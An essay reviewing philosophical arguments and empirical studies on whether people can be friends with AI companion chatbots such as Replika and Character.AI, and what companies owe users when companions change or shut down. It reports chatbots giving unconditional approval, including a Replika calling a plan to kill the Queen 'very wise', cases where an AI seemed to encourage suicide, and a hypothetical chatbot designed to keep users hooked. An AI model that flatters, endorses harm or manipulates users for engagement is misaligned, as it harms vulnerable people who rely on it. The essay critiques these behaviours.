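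Munn and Weijers respond to the worry about inequality by pointing to friendships between people with and without cognitive disabilities, which can be very unequal but are still real. They think people can be friends with dogs too. They add that AI will plausibly soon be at least our equal in knowledge and the ability to learn. These are good replies about unequal abilities, but they don't address unequal power. Klingsheim imagines Anya, who buys an AI called Em for company. Em grows to care about Anya, who likes Em but decides to sell Em because she wants a new car. Klingsheim argues that an AI capable of real friendship would be so like a person that owning it would be slavery, and that a slave and an owner could have at best a badly compromised friendship.

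Anya puts a new car ahead of Em's welfare, so she arguably fails the condition that excludes the con artist from friendship on the inclusive account. A kind owner who would never sell Em is a harder case for the account, because she and Em could be friends under it. Munn and Weijers would then have to explain separately what is wrong with owning a friend. Weijers distinguishes relationships that are not friendships from friendships with bad consequences, and that distinction would allow such an explanation.

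Munn and Weijers cite two studies to show that friendships with AI can feel real. In *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,854 public reviews of Replika and detailed written answers from 66 users to learn what kinds of everyday support people got from it. Pentina, Hancock and Xie (2023) surveyed 131 people from a Replika group on Reddit, whose average score was 4.22 out of 5 on a scale measuring how much they attributed human characteristics to the chatbot. In another part of their research, some less involved users said Replika was not a friend because it was not human, while some heavier users found it "more human than humans".

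These samples cannot show how most users feel, because people chose to write a review or join a group for enthusiasts, and those who lost interest are unlikely to be in the group. The Reddit survey also measured how human the chatbot seemed, not whether it seemed to be a friend. Still, the studies and the Facebook comments make it hard to deny that these friendships feel real to some users. But users' feelings, however many people share them, cannot show that a chatbot meets its half of the conditions for friendship, since the con artist's victim also feels that she has a friend.

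### Can a person be a friend to a chatbot?

Munn and Weijers treat the human's side of a friendship with an AI as easier to fulfil than the AI's side. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a human cannot be a friend to an AI. A friend cares about your good for your own sake, and they think nobody can care in that way about an AI, because it has no good of its own.

They explain the idea by saying that a chatbot is like a car rather than a camel. Regular oil changes are good for a car, and eating cacti is good for a camel. But what is good for a car depends on what people want cars for, whereas a camel can be healthy or sick regardless of what people want camels for.

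In the 2022 chapter, Weijers and Munn suggest that someone who lovingly restored a car and then sold it would want the new owner to look after it for the car's own sake. Lott and Hasselberger answer that car lovers care about a car's beauty or history, which are human interests. They add that if someone claimed to care only about the good of the car itself, we would wonder whether he thought it was alive.

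A Replika user might say that she cares about the character she talks to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply with Lamentbot, an imaginary chatbot that plays a miserable person so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, Lamentbot would be broken, so the character's happiness is different from the program's proper working. But people designed the character for their own purposes too, so Lott and Hasselberger conclude that it is also a tool with no good of its own.

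Helton (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*. A person may sincerely want to look after a chatbot, but if it has no interests of its own, nothing she does can count as caring for it for its own sake. She would be like someone who carefully maintains a swimming pool, which has no interests either.

Weijers maintains that things can be good or bad for an AI, as they can for a river, and that a software upgrade might help an AI develop. Lott and Hasselberger could answer that the upgrade is an improvement only by the designers' standards. Munn and Weijers have a better reply, since they already hold that a chatbot can have desires in the functional sense, and many philosophers think that getting what you want is good for you. If both claims are true, a chatbot has a good of its own. Helton, in a discussion with readers, resists the first claim and suggests that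 desires require experiences no chatbot has.

Lott and Hasselberger also accept that a dog bred to be a gentle companion has a good of its own, so serving a human purpose cannot by itself prevent something from having one. They distinguish the dog from the chatbot because the dog is alive, but they leave open whether only living things have a good of their own. Their objection is therefore not decisive, but it does show that it is no easier to establish that a human can wish a chatbot well than that a chatbot can wish a human well. If functional desires are not real desires, the chatbot does not wish its user well, and it probably has no good of its own for her to wish for either.

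### A chatbot designed to keep people talking

Even if a program can have good intentions, a commercial one may not. Klingsheim points out that companies earn more when people use their products more, which gives them a reason to build chatbots that "hook" users at the expense of their other activities and relationships. Klingsheim thinks an AI like that would be a bad friend or no friend at all.

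A chatbot built purely to maximise use would not be a friend by Munn and Weijers's own definition. Suppose a user tells her Replika at midnight that she has an exam at nine and ought to stop. A program that aims at her good will say goodnight, while one that aims to keep her talking will find another topic. She might find the two equally charming on all other evenings. But the second puts her welfare below its own goal, as the con artist does, and this indifference is enough to fail the condition even if it wishes her no harm. Munn and Weijers cannot say that it is really fond of her, because its intentions, in the functional sense, are what it steers towards.

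A company's motives do not determine its chatbot's goals. A company that only wants money could build a chatbot that puts users first, perhaps because satisfied users keep paying, just as a profit-making hospital can employ a devoted nurse. Weijers and Munn suggest that good outcomes for the user may be a chatbot's main or only ultimate goal. Their evidence is that Replika's makers programmed it to help and that it learns from its users' feedback.

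The feedback is weak evidence of good intentions, because a program that learns from ratings learns what its users like to hear. That may also be what is good for a lonely person who needs encouragement, but it probably isn't for someone about to spend her savings on a bad idea. The parenting droid was a convincing example because it did what was good for the child and not merely what the child asked. Weijers and Munn called friendship with AI "a current reality" in 2022, but on their definition that was true only if Replika would also have done what was good for its users when they wanted something else.

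## Whether friendships with AI are good, and what companies owe their users

Whether friendships with AI are good for people is a separate question from whether they are possible, because a real friend can be bad for someone and a chatbot can cheer someone up without being a friend. The answer also depends much more on evidence about users.

In their 2023 conference paper, Munn and Weijers argue that companion chatbots could help people who find human friendship difficult. A shy or awkward person could gain the confidence to approach people by practising on a chatbot that does not judge her. Someone who distrusts others after a trauma might find a chatbot less intimidating, and Munn and Weijers cite early work on designing one for survivors of sexual violence. A housebound person could have company without having to explain why she never goes out.

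These benefits are of two kinds. For shy or traumatised people, the chatbot would be a way back to human friends, so it succeeds only if they later spend more time with people. For a housebound person, the chatbot would itself be a friend, and could succeed without changing anything else in her life.

### Would AI displace human friends?

The obvious worry is that people will talk to chatbots instead of friends. Munn and Weijers reply that this resembles early objections to online friendship, and that dependence, depression and anxiety arise from human friendships too. They think we should ask whether human friends are really better, since people can turn out to be false friends, while a chatbot is always available and never gets sick of you. In the slides for the talk, they write more bluntly that AI can displace your human friends only if you have some, and that if you have none it is "clearly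 a net positive".

That overlooks the many people who have no friends now but could make some later. A student in her first week at university has no friends there to lose, but if she talks to an AI instead of going to dinner, she may not make the friends she would have met there. The paper is more careful than the slides, describing friendships with AI as valuable to the degree that they are rewarding and do not replace or deter more valuable relationships. Only studies of users can establish whether they replace or deter those relationships.

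Munn and Weijers conclude that nobody has a moral responsibility to discourage friendships with AI, and that there may be reasons to press governments and companies to protect these friendships. They accept that such friendships could raise practical concerns if they become widespread.

### Four warning signs

A year later, Weijers and Munn (2024) turned to those practical grounds in *AI companions can relieve loneliness*. They describe four "red flags" and say that the more of them a companion raises, the more likely it is to be bad for its user.

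The first is unconditional approval. Many users say they like this most about Replika, but a companion that always takes your side may support a terrible idea. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise". He broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow and received a nine-year sentence. Weijers and Munn suspect that constant praise could also do harm. They cite a Dutch study of 120 parent-child pairs in which excessive praise from parents predicted lower self-esteem in their children. Adults may not respond to a chatbot as children do to their parents, however.

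Weijers and Munn also worry that users can abuse a companion without consequence. If it objects to cruelty but comes back every time, its user may come to believe that people who say no do not mean it. Their third concern is that easy gratification from sexual content could put users off the effort that a sexual relationship with a person requires. Their last concern is corporate ownership. When Replika's owner cut off sexual content in early 2023, apparently because of legal threats in Italy, users learned how little control they had over a relationship that mattered to them. The owner later reversed the decision.

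The conclusions of the two texts are consistent, since the paper denies that friendship with AI is bad in principle and the article describes ways in which actual products can be bad. But the article weakens some of the paper's arguments. The 2024 article lists unconditional support as its first warning sign, though the 2023 paper counted it as an advantage of chatbots over people. The paper also held that the risks were not unique to AI and not obviously greater than those of human friendship, but a company can switch off an AI friend, a risk that human friendship does not carry. The slides conclude that only bad human friends need to worry about AI friends, which is hard to reconcile with the article. In their 2025 article, Munn and Weijers argue, more defensibly, that such friendships can be valuable in some current contexts and many future ones.

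### What surveys of users have found

The most striking evidence Weijers and Munn cite of a benefit is a Stanford study of a thousand lonely students who used Replika. By their account, 30 of the students said the chatbot had deterred them from suicide, although the researchers had not asked about it. Those answers are hard to dismiss, but because all the students used Replika, the study cannot show how they would have fared without it.

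In RNZ's *AI chatbot relationships have 'risks and benefits', experts say* (2025), Weijers contrasted that 3 per cent with at least two documented cases of users who killed themselves after conversations in which an AI seemed to encourage them. He added that the user often raises the idea first and the AI then responds supportively. If so, these deaths are the worst examples of the harm that an AI's unconditional approval can do.

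In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. Only 11.8 per cent named companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "companion". People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (regression coefficient −0.48, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). More intensive use of chatbots in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

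Users with few friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, so unhappiness may have led them to the chatbot. A single survey cannot show which came first. But Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that companionship use weakened the link between a small social network and low wellbeing. This counts against Munn and Weijers's expectation that isolated people would benefit most.

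*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, comes closer to testing displacement. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who were still heavily engaged with chatbots had lower wellbeing, even after the researchers controlled for their initial wellbeing. Lower in-person contact mainly explained the link.

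This is weak evidence that chatbots displace people. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbots reduced it or whether people who already saw few others kept using chatbots. The effects were small, and 63 per cent of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the site that recruited them.

### What randomised trials have found

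Randomised trials avoid the problem that people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika made no significant overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. This is evidence against both the hope that companion chatbots improve people's social lives and the fear that they harm them, at least over three weeks.

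Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting another new student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about nine per cent. Chatting with Sam improved students' moods but didn't ease their loneliness any more than journaling did.

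Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of empathy does not explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, the lead author, suggests that people also need to give support, which they cannot do with a chatbot. Some Replika users described by Munn and Weijers would disagree, since they try to look after their chatbots, but they have had much longer than two weeks to become attached. The comparison with human partners was also slightly uneven. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

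The largest trials tested what happens when a chatbot behaves more like a friend. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered an AI model's internal workings to produce versions that ranged from one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship to one that was cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 to talk with one only once.

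In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship in future. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to the colder ones. Kirk and colleagues had no comparison group that went without AI, so they cannot say whether chatbots in general help or harm.

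They also found that 23 per cent of the daily users came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. For these users, continued use is poor evidence that the conversations are rewarding, contrary to what Munn and Weijers had assumed.

Chatbots provide short-term relief from loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that participants in a week-long experiment felt less lonely after each daily session. Design may also matter, since *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which a companion built to promote wellness improved students' wellbeing compared with students who did not receive it.

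None of these trials concentrated on the housebound or traumatised people for whom Munn and Weijers had the highest hopes. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, thinks companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as the elderly. The evidence favours texting a classmate over talking to a chatbot for people who can easily reach others, but it shows very little either way for people who cannot. A trial with housebound people would be well worth running.

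In *AI companions*, a book chapter on how AI companions are likely to affect wellbeing, Weijers and Munn (2026) suggest that a billion people may soon consider an AI their friend. If they are right, even a small average effect on wellbeing would matter a great deal.

### When a company ends a friendship

Munn and Weijers wrote about corporate ownership in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends* (2022), before they listed it as a warning sign. They asked readers to imagine that a corporation had killed their best friend. The law forbids this if the friend is a person, and in many places if it is a pet, but Munn and Weijers knew of no legislation that protected digital friends.

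Their main example is a small change to Replika. In late 2020 its owner put some features behind a paywall, and many users found that their companion would no longer hug them. The hugs were only text, but users wrote that they had felt real support from them. The company said the loss was an unintended side effect. Munn and Weijers argue that losing the whole companion would be far worse, especially for people without good human friends, and could lead to suicidal thoughts.

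Munn and Weijers compare the emotional harm of ending a service to pollution. Product stewardship laws make companies responsible for the environmental harm a product causes over its whole life, because companies often ignore harm to others. They want companies to accept a similar responsibility for emotional harm, and suggest legislation if companies refuse. A company would have to state the risks of treating its product as a friend, explain what updates might do, give reasonable warning of major changes or a shutdown, and tell users where to find grief support.

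This argument works even if a chatbot cannot be a friend, because it requires only that users become attached and grieve. But the duties are weaker than the laws that inspired them. Stewardship schemes can make a manufacturer take back its old products or pay for their disposal, while these duties mostly require a company to provide information. A month's warning lets a user say goodbye, but she still loses her companion. For metaverses, Munn and Weijers later suggested compensation and help with moving data, and it is hard to see why companion chatbots should be different.

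Voluntary duties are also least reliable when a company is collapsing. Forever Voices, another companion service, shut down without notice after its founder was arrested over a fire in his apartment. A promise to warn users would probably have made no difference, but a law requiring companies to set aside money for an orderly closure might have.

### Planning for the end

Companies have continued to change and close AI companions. When the Soulmate app shut down in 2023, users organised digital funerals. Character.AI later banned under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) consider the ban necessary but note that some users described it as "absolute hell".

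To find out how people experience such losses, they collected 307,717 usable posts from five Reddit communities. In a random sample of 500, a tenth were about a companion ending or changing. Users who saw their companion as more human tended to grieve more intensely, and those who thought a change was reversible could get stuck trying to fix it. Users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. People who post in these communities are probably more attached than most users, but the finding about closure supports Munn and Weijers's call for advance warning, which gives users time to end things in their own way.

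Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companies plan from the start for how a companion will end. A companion should give users clear closure, help them recover without dwelling on the loss, let them practise social skills in role-play that is plainly fictional, and direct them towards other people. One of their designs is a cloud-shaped companion with a limited life that its user knows about from the beginning.

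Munn and Weijers want to safeguard friendships with AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues go further and partly depart from that aim, because they want to prepare people to leave these friendships for human ones. That would suit a shy person using a chatbot for practice, but it would serve a housebound person badly, since she might lose her companion at a planned time and have nobody to replace it.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that no major platform had introduced planned endings. California has passed safety rules for chatbots, but they expect rules that protect vulnerable users to lead to more endings without making them gentler. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) list vulnerability to a product's closure as one such trait, and argue that the harms companions cause are hard to address under existing law. The duties that Munn and Weijers proposed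 have mostly not been put into practice.

### Companions that cannot leave

Most AI companions cannot walk away from a user, though users can usually walk away from them. In his December 2025 talk, Weijers says this does not prevent the two from being friends. He uses the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's play *No Exit*, in which people are stuck in a room together for ever. He argues that people in that position would be friends if they wished each other well and enjoyed each other's company.

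The comparison is not quite fair, because people locked in a room can still refuse to speak to each other. If they talk anyway, that is some evidence of how they feel. A companion chatbot normally replies to whatever its user types, so its replies are much weaker evidence. Still, Weijers needs only one case of friends who cannot leave to show that friendship does not require the freedom to leave, and Sartre's room provides one.

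Weijers nevertheless thinks that companions should be able to end a relationship, particularly if the user is abusive or too young for the service. A companion that must put up with anything may encourage abuse, which would make its user a worse person and damage his relationships with others. But a vulnerable person could suffer if her companion left because of something she said in distress, so Weijers wants the companion to warn the user and try to resolve the problem first. If it does leave, the user could start again with a new companion, and the company could go on making money.

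The fresh start protects vulnerable users, but it also weakens the deterrent. A user who cares about his companion might behave to avoid losing their shared history, but one who enjoys being cruel, whom it is most important to restrain, could have another companion within minutes. Limiting how often someone could start again would help.

### Separating kinds of optimism

In the abstract for a July conference talk, Munn (2026) distinguishes several ways of being optimistic or pessimistic about friendship with AI. Someone might be optimistic about the technology and expect AI friends to soon do a fair share of what companies say they can already do. They might separately be optimistic about what those friends would add to human relationships and experiences, how companies will implement them, or how governments will regulate them.

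Munn and Weijers's 2023 paper was mostly optimistic about the technology and its benefits, while the warning signs of 2024 mainly concern how it is implemented and regulated. Even if an AI companion became much better at working out what a lonely person needs, the company that owns it could still shut it down without notice.
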